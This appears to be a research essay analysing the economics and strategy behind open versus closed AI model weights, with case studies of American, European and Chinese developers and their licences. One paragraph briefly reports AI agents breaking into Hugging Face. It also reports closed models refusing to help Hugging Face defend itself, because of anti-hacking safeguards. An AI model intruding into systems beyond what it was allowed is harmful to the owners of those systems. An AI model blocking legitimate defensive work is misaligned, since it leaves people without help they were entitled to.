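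In this theory, a company's willingness to release its weights rises with its size up to a point, then falls. In the data, large technology companies were more likely than others to open their models. But the paper dates from January 2025, when Meta was still releasing the weights of its best models, and Meta has since moved to closed models.

### When customers learn a model

Xu and colleagues ask how a developer keeps a customer, leaving aside differences in quality. In the first period, the customer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the developer's model. In the second period, a rival model arrives and the customer can switch to it.

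Openness has two effects here. It makes the model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. But some of what the developer publishes, such as tools and configurations, also makes the rival's model easier to adapt later. Against this, the customer gains experience that is useful only with the first developer's models. Let $Q$ be how much the customer uses the model in the first period, $k$ how much it learns from each unit of use, and $\eta$ the degree of openness. At equal prices, the customer stays if

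$$kQ \ge \eta.$$

The developer can respond in three ways, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave in the second period. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to make the customer stay. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee, so the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. That learning lets the developer be fairly open and still keep the customer.

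The table gives the developer's total profit under each strategy, calculated from the paper's formulas. The fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can be at most 1.5, as in one of the paper's examples.

| Learning ($k$) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | 1.41 |

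When customers learn little from experience, the developer would need so much secrecy to keep them that it does better by taking the money now. At a medium level of learning, customers are worth keeping and secrecy is the cheapest way to keep them, so openness drops sharply. At a high level, openness rises again because experience ties customers to the developer more strongly than openness loosens the tie.

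Nobody has measured $k$, so it isn't clear which of these cases applies to AI. Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment in which application teams get different amounts of practice with one model and then adapt both that model and a rival's to new tasks. Openness in this theory includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. A developer that plays Defend might therefore publish its weights and hold back everything else.

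### What competition does to leaders and laggards

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats AI development as a race in which each developer cares only about its position relative to its best rival. Releasing a model brings help from the outside community, but it also helps the other developers. A developer therefore releases only if the community's help is worth more than the resulting improvement in its best rival.

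Suppose the leader has 100 points of progress, the second developer 90 and a laggard 70, and that any of them would gain 3 points from the community by releasing its weights. If the leader releases, the second developer learns a lot and gains 8 points. The leader gains only 3, so it would do better to stay closed. If the laggard releases, the leader learns almost nothing new and gains 1 point, so the laggard ends up 2 points closer to the front. The second developer may gain more, but this doesn't matter to the laggard unless the second developer overtakes the leader. So if everyone is closed, the developers at the back have the strongest reason to release their weights.

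Habibi and Qiu and colleagues also conclude that openness suits laggards, but the theories disagree about what happens when a race gets closer. Habibi argues that a leader whose lead shrinks has less income to protect and so becomes more likely to release. Mladenovic and colleagues argue that the size of the lead has no effect, because the decision depends only on how much the release would help the best rival. In Xu and colleagues' theory, a developer has no reason to restrict openness until a rival arrives. More competition therefore has no clear effect on a leader's decision, but it probably makes a laggard more likely to release.

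Competition can also reduce what a developer loses by releasing an old model's weights. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues of two developers racing to release new versions, the lead changed eight to twelve times a year when a new version cost less than 1% of annual revenue to release. A developer that expects its rival to overtake its model within weeks loses little by publishing the weights once that happens.

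None of this covers competition among laggards. In the race theory, a developer considers only its best rival, so a laggard doesn't mind if another laggard passes it. In a real market, however, laggards compete for the same customers.

In an invented example, two laggards each earn $5 million a year from closed models. If one of them releases its weights, it earns $7 million from complements and new customers, while the other's income falls to $2 million because its customers now have a free alternative. If both release, they split the $7 million and earn $3.5 million each. Each developer therefore earns more by releasing, whether the other stays closed ($7 million instead of $5 million) or also releases ($3.5 million instead of $2 million). So both release, and each ends up earning $1.5 million less than when both were closed.

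If four such laggards compete for the same $7 million, three release their weights and earn about $2.3 million each. The fourth stays closed and earns $2 million, because a four-way split would bring it only $1.75 million. Competition between laggards can therefore produce many open models that earn very little, but once enough laggards have released, it discourages the rest from doing so. If outsiders write shared software only when enough models are open, releases can instead encourage further releases.

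The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 is some evidence that laggards hurt one another. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, fell by 35% and those in MiniMax by 17%. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until then. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models but have large other businesses, and their shares fell by only about 1%.

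Investors were probably reacting to a better open model rather than a cheaper one, because a standard set of tests cost 3.4 times as much to run on Moonshot's Kimi K3 as on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Over the same days, companies reported earnings, chip stocks fell and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed. The paper doesn't separate the effects of these events from the effect of Kimi K3's release.

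None of the theories of Qiu, Xu and Mladenovic and their colleagues includes hosts that sell a developer's own open model for less than the developer charges, or the option of selling access for a few months before publishing the weights. They also leave out distillation, which reduces what a developer can protect by staying closed.

They also assume the developer will build its next model. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a forum post, explains why it might not. Suppose a closed developer's current model scores 100 and its next one would score 110. If the best open model scores 95, the new model would widen the lead from 5 points to 15. If the open model scores 105, the new model would take the developer from no lead to a lead of 5. The developer then gains half as much from training the new model, and might not train it. A release can therefore change how fast the frontier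 moves, which in turn changes the value of the next release.

### Legal duties and exemptions

Governments can influence the decision by giving open models lighter duties. The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but Qiu and colleagues note that developers lose the exemption if they charge for the model. The exemption also doesn't cover models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and the Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was below that threshold, but larger open models may not be. Mladenovic and colleagues add that such exemptions ignore whether a developer is ahead of its competitors or behind them. Less paperwork might persuade a trailing developer that was already close to releasing its weights, but it matters little to a leader with billions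 in sales.

The definition of "open" also differs between jurisdictions. Under Singapore's framework for generative AI, an open-source model should come with the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it, but almost no prominent model does.

A strict legal definition of openness can lead a developer to release less than a looser one would. In the theory of Qiu and colleagues, a developer pays a penalty if its model falls short of the legal threshold for openness. Take the strong model from the earlier example, which earns 0.8 closed and 0.205 fully open, and set the penalty at 0.5. If only full openness counts, the developer stays closed and pays the penalty, because the 0.3 it keeps is more than the 0.205 it would earn by complying. If half openness is enough, it complies, because it then earns 0.41. Both rules leave this developer with less than the 0.8 it earns without a rule,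 but for weak models a moderate rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off than no rule.

Xu and colleagues identify a different danger, which they call the openness trap. If the law requires full openness from a developer that would otherwise play Dominate, the developer can no longer keep its customer. It then has no reason to charge a low fee now in the hope of future sales, so it switches to Harvest. In the example with $k$ at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the customer's use of the model falls by 42% in the first period. In the second period, the rival's model is easier to adapt, but use rises by only 4%. The total benefit to developers, customers and the public falls by about 3%.

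In this example, the trap appears only in a narrow range of $k$, from about 0.257 to 0.267, the highest value the theory allows with these numbers. At 0.25, the developer also plays Dominate, but the same duty raises the total benefit by 6%. A duty of full openness always helps under Defend and changes nothing under Harvest. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience to a rival's model. The trap is a reason to check how prices would respond to such a duty, but not a strong argument against one.

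The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require documents, such as summaries of training data or safety plans, but neither requires anyone to publish weights. Some of these documents go only to regulators or business customers. Documents that stay with a regulator do little to help a rival, so the trap would apply mainly to material that developers must make public.

Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. Xu and colleagues show that if a government pays part of a customer's bill for using AI models, a developer close to the border between Dominate and Defend may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. The customer would then pay more than before and use the model less.

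The law can also discourage release. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and leave the lead in open models to other countries. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, such rules would act like a higher cost of release. They would mostly deter developers of weaker models from releasing them, and would hardly affect a leader that would stay closed anyway.

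## Why have American and European developers opened some models and closed others?

The largest American developers usually sell their best model and give away a smaller or older one. Companies at the frontier have done this for years, but those behind it are less predictable. Meta closed its models after falling behind, and opened a large model again only when it had a better one to sell.

In RedMonk's September count, 51% of 96 models were open in some form. A small model for laptops has the same weight in the count as a company's flagship, and most American open models are small, so the market is less evenly divided than that figure suggests. The count also doesn't show how often companies change their minds. OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba have all changed their terms from one version to the next, so a developer's policy is better understood model by model.

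### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would give more people access to AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By 2025, he was also writing about the risks of very capable AI and had begun to say that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened.

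Industry analysts suggested a less idealistic motive, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can run AI models for customers in their own clouds, but Meta has no cloud business. Publishing Llama's weights let those companies host the model for Meta. Meta also had hardly any sales of model access to lose by publishing them.

Meta's releases slowed before they stopped. RedMonk notes that Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model. The largest Llama 3.1 came 96 days after its announcement, and the largest Llama 4, called Behemoth, never came out. The smaller Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were a failure. Meta later admitted that it had used special unreleased versions to get better benchmark scores. It then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and rebuilt its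 AI research around him.

The first result was Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026. People could use it only on Meta's website and in its app, apart from a private API preview for selected users (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, pointed out that this made the model even less accessible than rivals' closed models, which anyone could pay to use.

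Muse Spark scored 89.5% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, behind the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It led on a difficult health benchmark, but Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and long tasks. RedMonk quotes a description of the model as "not suitable for open sourcing". However, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models.

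Meta kept the first part of that promise on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it distilled from Muse Spark. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Mozilla's chief technology officer almost certainly had Glimmer in mind when he wrote in September that a major American lab had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks. Verdict reported at the launch that people could already download the weights, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced software support the same day, so RedMonk seems to be mistaken in describing the weights as promised but late.

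Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described it as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would release the weights in the coming weeks and that its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases.

Meta released the weights 66 days later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. The company had built version 1.3, and three days before the release it had launched the stronger Muse Wonder, which customers can use only through Meta's API and products, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Wang said Meta would not open its strongest model but would keep releasing good open ones, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026).

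Muse Spark Open is still a large release. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, so it can run on two expensive desktop computers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many but not all developers use it for free. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it was the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had roughly halved that week.

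### Why Meta changed its mind twice

Zuckerberg gave much the same reasons in 2026 as in 2024. He called open-source AI a "positive and important force" that gives people power and prevents centralisation, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. In an essay published with Glimmer, he added that American open models should be the best in the world, and he asked Washington to remove competitive hurdles they face, including disadvantages in training data.

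He may well believe this, but it cannot explain the timing, because Meta closed its models and then partly reopened them while its stated ideals stayed the same. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, reassure investors and gain a political argument for support from users and the government. The essay's requests to Washington fit the political motive.

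Meta's business had also changed since 2023, when it gave its models away and did not sell access to them. By August 2026 it was selling Muse Spark 1.2 through an API, with a cheaper version for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and the model's answers. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* confirms that both versions use the same weights, so the discount is payment for the data. A customer who runs the open model elsewhere gives Meta neither fees nor data. That gave Meta a reason to wait for Muse Wonder before publishing the weights, although it has not said this was why it waited.

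### OpenAI and Google release their second best

OpenAI first held back a model, GPT-2, in 2019 because it worried that people would use it to flood the internet with spam and that it would produce racist or otherwise offensive text. Nine months later, OpenAI published the full weights and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Google and Nvidia had trained larger models, so OpenAI also gave up less than it would have at the start.

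OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed partly for commercial reasons. When it launched its API in June 2020, it explained that selling access would help to pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused an API. Publishing GPT-3's weights would have removed that source of income and the ability to cut off misuse. RedMonk sees this period as when developers realised that they could make models scarce and charge for them.

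OpenAI published no weights for another major language model until August 2025. In January of that year, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the policy was not its highest priority. In August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 license and, two days later, the closed GPT-5.

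Competition from China probably influenced the decision, since Altman made the comment in answer to a question soon after DeepSeek released R1. But gpt-oss put little of OpenAI's income at risk, because customers who wanted the company's best model still had to pay for GPT-5.

Google has followed the same policy without such abrupt changes. It sells Gemini and gives away Gemma, a family of smaller models that it distils from Gemini. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, was the first generation under Apache 2.0, and its largest version had 31 billion parameters. *Open weights are quietly closing up*, an essay from mid-2026, ranks both Gemma and gpt-oss behind the leading Chinese open models and warns that licences are becoming stricter across the industry.

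RedMonk attributes Google's approach to its advertising profits, which can pay for the models, and to the customers the models bring to its cloud. This explanation fits Gemini better than Gemma, since many people run Gemma on their own machines and pay Google nothing for computing. Google may instead release Gemma to get programmers used to its tools, so that they choose Gemini when they need a stronger model.

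The open models from OpenAI, Google and Meta have one thing in common, which is that each company had a better closed model on sale at the time or within days:

| Open model | Weights published | Parameters | Licence | Better closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | About 120 and 20 billion | Apache 2.0 | GPT-5 |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Up to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
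| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | Muse Model License | Muse Wonder |

The one large model in the table also has the most restrictive licence. A 30-billion-parameter model is unlikely to replace a flagship, so its developer risks little by letting anyone use it for any purpose. But a company that downloads an 816-billion-parameter model might otherwise have paid Meta for access.

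A company's public support for open weights is therefore a poor guide to what it will release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the technology industry's letter in favour of open models in July 2026, and OpenAI and Google signed it a day later. The letter opposed restrictions on open models, so the two companies could sign it and still keep their own best models closed.

### Anthropic's reasons for releasing nothing

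Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. According to RedMonk, the company has consistently said it objects to open weights mainly because nobody can enforce safeguards on them, not because open models compete with its own. It worries about attacks on software and about biological and nuclear weapons. RedMonk finds the worries about weapons somewhat overstated, because someone trying to build one faces practical obstacles that a hacker does not.

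Anthropic at first refused to offer Claude Mythos to the general public, even as a paid product, because it feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit security flaws. This is the best evidence that the company means what it says, since a company that cared only about income would have had good reason to sell the model.

Safety is a less convincing reason for keeping old models closed. The Claude models of 2023 are far weaker than open models that anyone can download, so publishing their weights would add little danger. Anthropic might still hesitate because the weights could reveal something about how it designs models, which is as much a commercial concern as a safety one, or because it does not want to set a precedent. RedMonk also attributes some of American developers' reluctance to release weights to fear of distillation, and published weights would give a rival the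 full token probabilities that an API can hide.

Safeguards can also hinder people who are defending themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help. They refused because of their safeguards against hacking, so it turned to Z.ai's open GLM. The incident shows that closed models have a security drawback that Anthropic's argument has to take into account, though it does not show that open models make the world safer overall, since attackers can use GLM too.

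### Large open models from behind the frontier

Amazon, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Nvidia have released large models that were well behind the best closed ones. Their motives are easier to guess than the leaders', because none of the four gave away a model that could have led the market.

Amazon's release is the most surprising. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, told analysts at the company's re:Invent conference in 2025 that open models are expensive to develop and often have no obvious way to recoup the cost. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he said. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which is now the strongest American open model, though it is about six months behind the closed frontier.

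Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. Its likely motive, inferred from its huge cloud business, was to sell more cloud computing. Customers can run Ergo on a competitor's cloud, and Amazon's cloud already offered other companies' open models, including Muse Spark Open, so Ergo helps that business only if it brings in sales that those models would not. It might do so among American customers who refuse to use a Chinese model, because Ergo was better than the other American models they could download.

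Mistral, the leading European developer, announced Large 4 in mid-October 2026, and The Next Web reported late that month that the trillion-parameter model's weights were out. Lambert notes that Meta published the weights of a better model before Mistral published those of Large 4. Lambert gives Large 4 a score of 38, apparently on the Intelligence Index. If so, it was far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on that index that October.

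Mistral has changed its policy several times. It kept the first Large model closed in February 2024, published the second under a research licence, and put the third under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. It sells API access, a chatbot and help with running models on customers' own machines. Open weights suit the last business because European banks and governments that want to keep their data in-house need a model they can install. Some of Mistral's licences restrict commercial use, which presumably helped it charge such customers.

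Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under an Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July 2026. The company was already selling Tinker, a service that lets customers train open models further on their own data. Inkling gives those customers another model to adapt, so its release can bring in income even if nobody pays for the model itself. Most model start-ups lack a complementary product like Tinker.

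Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips that most AI developers use. RedMonk thinks the company simply wants to sell as much hardware as possible, and that its profit margins are high enough to pay for the models. Nvidia has put 19 models under OpenMDW, a licence that the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models because software licences did not fit them well.

Nvidia also has a reason to release its own open models. Customers can leave Nvidia more easily if open models work well on every chip. Meta, for example, released Muse Spark Open with software adapted to chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia, and the adaptations made the model run up to 3% faster overall on one AMD chip. With Nemotron, Nvidia can make sure at least one good open model works best on its own hardware.

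RedMonk considers Inkling and Nemotron rare exceptions among the largest and best open models, which are otherwise Chinese. But by Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been ahead of every Western one in October without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection. That count puts Inkling and the Nemotron models of the time behind all of those Chinese models.

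### Do leaders close and laggards open?

Most theories of AI releases predict that leading developers keep their models closed, because they have more sales to lose, and that laggards open theirs. The prediction about leaders fits very well, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep their best models closed, and so does Meta now that it describes Muse Wonder as a frontier model.

The main exception is GPT-1, which OpenAI published in 2018, when it was among the best language models. Hardly anyone was paying for language models then, and since the theory depends on lost sales, this exception is only weak evidence against it.

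The second half of the claim, that companies behind the frontier release their weights, fits the evidence less well. Amazon was behind for years while it sold its Nova models as closed products. In April 2026 Microsoft also launched its own closed models as an alternative to the OpenAI models it resells. Mistral was behind when it closed its first Large model. All of these companies had little to lose by releasing weights because they were behind, but that was not enough to make them want to do it.

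Meta is the hardest case to explain with this theory. In July 2024, its largest Llama 3.1 model was open and close behind the frontier. Meta closed its models after Llama 4 failed, although the theory predicts that it would become more open. One possible explanation is that companies care about future sales as well as current ones. In April 2026, Meta was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure and called Muse Spark the first step towards larger models. If it expected to reach the frontier soon, it had future sales to protect even though its current model was behind.

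The prediction works better for models than for companies. Every open model in the table was weaker than a closed model from the same developer, whether that developer was at the frontier, like OpenAI and Google, or catching up, like Meta. A developer's own product range seems to be a better guide to which models it will open than its position relative to competitors.

### Do sellers of complements open?

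The prediction that companies selling complements to their models will release the weights fits Nvidia well, and Thinking Machines on a smaller scale. Anthropic is also consistent with the prediction, because it sells little besides access to its models and releases none of their weights.

But the prediction fits the cloud companies poorly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing, yet Google's Gemini and the models Microsoft launched in April are closed. Amazon sold cloud computing both when Garman made his remark and when it released Ergo a year later, so its cloud business alone cannot explain the change. Meta, which had no cloud business, was more open than any of them for years.

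Developers have opened some models partly because cloud companies would rather let somebody else pay for the training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers download Muse Spark Open through their clouds on the day of its release, and none of the three had paid to train it.

Almost every large technology company sells something that complements AI. Meta does too, since its advertising business can pay for its models and better AI can keep people in its apps for longer. But Meta had the same advertising business when it opened Llama, when it closed Muse Spark and when it released Muse Spark Open. That business can explain why Meta can afford to give models away, but not why its decisions changed.

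OpenAI is a different kind of exception, because it released gpt-oss without a cloud, chip or advertising business on the scale of its rivals'. But it had a stronger closed model, GPT-5, to sell. A programmer who starts with a free OpenAI model may move to the paid one when a task gets too hard. On this view, the complement that OpenAI, Google and Meta sell is their own stronger model, and they can keep opening models only as long as they have a better closed one.

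## Why do Chinese developers release their strongest models?

Chinese developers probably release their strongest models because they give up little by doing so. Most lack the chips to serve everyone who wants their models, and a company that stopped releasing weights on its own could lose users to Chinese rivals whose models were still free. The government encourages open releases but doesn't require them. Some of the companies have also been less open than their reputation. Alibaba sold its best models only through an API until 2026, and Alibaba and Moonshot now limit what large hosting companies can do with their flagship models without paying.

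### Four companies, four policies

DeepSeek has become more open. It published V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which ruled out some uses, and R1 a month later under the permissive MIT licence. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is also under the MIT licence.

Z.ai sold its GLM-4 flagship only through an API in early 2024, but released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July 2025 and has since used that licence for models such as GLM-5.3-Flash. Moonshot also kept its Kimi models closed until 2025, and released its first large open model, Kimi K2, in July of that year.

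Alibaba has published Qwen weights since 2023, but for a long time it held back its best models. Customers could use Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025), Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and the Plus models only through Alibaba's services. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max, though only the small version came with a standard open-source licence.

| Model | Weights published | Main licence terms |
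|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | MIT |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | By August 2026 | MIT |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion parameters | Summer 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Summer 2026 | Restricts large commercial use |

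Moonshot changed its licence terms substantially between K2.6 and K3. According to *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a company using K2.6 had to show the name "Kimi K2.6" in its product if it had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to the model or help customers train it further need a separate agreement with Moonshot if their total revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (虎嗅网, 2026). The new revenue threshold is a twelfth of the old one, and companies above it may have to pay instead of just displaying a name.

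The K3 threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue therefore needs an agreement before it has earned anything from K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting K3 doesn't need one. Companies that run K3 only for their own staff are exempt, whatever their size.

### Too few chips

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and paused new subscriptions three days later, according to *Kimi K3全面开源* from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). It published the weights on 27 July. Fireworks, Together AI and several other foreign platforms supported the model that same day, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (Zhang 张, 2026). Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the release let Moonshot spread K3 far beyond its own computers.

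The shortage that week did not cause the release, because Moonshot had been publishing its models' weights for a year. But in a lasting shortage, a developer loses less revenue by releasing weights, because the companies that host the model mostly take customers the developer could not have served anyway. The developer gains little from these customers, because they pay the hosts. A company short of chips could also raise its prices, as DeepSeek did in August, when it increased its peak-hour API price by 350%.

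Alibaba and Baidu run large clouds and have kept flagship models closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no comparable cloud business, have released theirs. That fits the explanation, but Moonshot and Z.ai kept their best models closed in 2024, when they presumably had even fewer chips. Something else must have changed their minds, most likely the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which showed how much attention an open model could attract.

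### Foreign customers and Chinese servers

A foreign company may not want to send contracts or medical records to a Chinese developer's servers. Governments have similar worries, and Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025. With open weights, a customer can run a Chinese model on its own machines or through an American host.

Chinese open models have become popular abroad. RedMonk cites a report that their share of companies' usage on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. But that figure doesn't separate requests answered on Chinese servers from those answered elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the growth abroad to lower prices and better models. Many foreigners use DeepSeek's own app and API.

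Releasing a model's weights doesn't remove every concern about using it. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of programmers named security, privacy or legal compliance as a challenge in using open models. The survey had no question specifically about Chinese models.

Distrust helps explain why foreign customers want the weights, but it is a weaker explanation for why developers release them, because a customer who chooses an American host pays that host rather than the developer. Moonshot is trying to get a share of this revenue through K3's licence. By August it was discussing agreements with Microsoft and the cloud company DigitalOcean that would give it up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Huxiu found no sign yet of significant income from such agreements.

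### The price war at home

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2 and sold access to it at a very low price, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. When everyone sells access at close to cost, a developer has little profit to protect by keeping its weights secret.

Chinese developers have since raised their prices and continued to release weights. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew fivefold. If every customer paid the full increase, its API income grew about ninefold. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model, although Z.ai's increase came earlier.

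Both companies kept using the MIT licence, so a price war can't be the only reason for releasing weights. DeepSeek may be able to charge more and stay open because it runs its models more cheaply than other hosts can. A developer that can't undercut other hosts has more reason to restrict them, and Moonshot and Alibaba added licence conditions aimed at hosts in the same year.

### Recruitment, reputation and conviction

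Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing research and weights was more a cultural choice than a commercial one. He thought that engineers took pride in having others build on their work, and that publishing attracted them to the company.

A release brings attention. K3 collected more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in half an hour, and the site's chief executive called it the fastest-growing release there so far. A release is also better proof of skill than a research paper, because outsiders can test the weights. Small models would impress fewer people, which may explain why companies publish their strongest ones too. It is harder to tell whether releases help them hire, and OpenAI and Anthropic recruit very well without publishing their best models.

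Some founders also seem to believe in openness for its own sake. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua University professor who co-founded Z.ai, led the academic group that published GLM-130B in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when few people would have paid for such a model. That is decent evidence that he believed in openness, but Z.ai kept GLM-4 closed in early 2024, when a market existed and Tang presumably held much the same views.

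Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has made a more commercial argument. He told The Paper and other outlets that if open models become as capable as closed ones, open source will be the "absolute winner", because everyone who builds on an open model benefits and finds new uses for it. His forecast conflicts with the theories in which a developer has more reason to close as its model improves. Open models may be used more, as Yang expects, but their developers would still need to earn money from that use. K3's licence suggests that Moonshot does not expect popularity alone to bring in enough.

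### Encouragement from the state

RedMonk considers open models part of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It points to an $8 billion national fund that helps support companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Private money matters too. DeepSeek alone reportedly raised $15 billion in October, almost twice the size of the national fund, from investors including the internet company Tencent.

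The Chinese government evidently doesn't require companies to publish their weights, since Alibaba kept its Max models closed for a long time and Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed after publishing the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes private talks since June 2026 in which officials considered limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, open and closed. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. State support makes releases easier, but it probably didn't start them, and it could be withdrawn.

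### Does rivalry keep the models open?

Competition can lead lagging developers to keep releasing their weights even if they would all earn more by stopping together, because a developer that stops alone loses customers to the others' free models. But if one of them trains a model good enough to earn more closed than open, it will keep the weights closed, whatever its rivals do.

Recent licence changes are evidence of both pressures. Alibaba's decision to publish a flagship fits the idea that closing its models hurts a developer if its rivals stay open, since by then DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all had strong models that anyone could download. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also eased its restrictions. It banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model without permission, but its next model, M3, has a $20 million revenue threshold like K3's. Nobody outside these companies knows whether they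 changed their terms because they were losing users.

As Moonshot approached the frontier, it released K3, the strongest open model at the time, under stricter terms than K2.6. Huxiu argues that companies can start charging for weights now that open models are nearly as good as closed ones. In *免费的代价* (钛媒体), the Chinese technology site TMTPost likewise describes licences as a new way to charge foreign customers.

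Competition also limits how much Moonshot can ask for. A host that doesn't want to pay 30% of its revenue from K3 can offer DeepSeek V4 Pro instead and pay nothing. The terms are unlikely to drive away ordinary users, who can still download K3 and use it at work for free. The terms would hardly affect independent Chinese hosts either. SiliconFlow, the largest of them according to Huxiu, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The likely targets are big cloud companies, mostly foreign ones.

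Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test so far of whether rivalry keeps strong models open. It came close to the best closed models in October, so Moonshot had more to sell than any open developer before it, but Moonshot still published the weights within weeks. Rivalry seems to have been enough to keep that model open, though it didn't stop Baidu from closing ERNIE 5.0. No Chinese developer has yet had to decide whether to release the weights of a model that was clearly the best in the world.

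### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers (商务部, 2026).

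A large model needs a licence if it meets any one of several conditions, as Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains:

- its developer trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data"
- its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it is among the ten most capable models in the world

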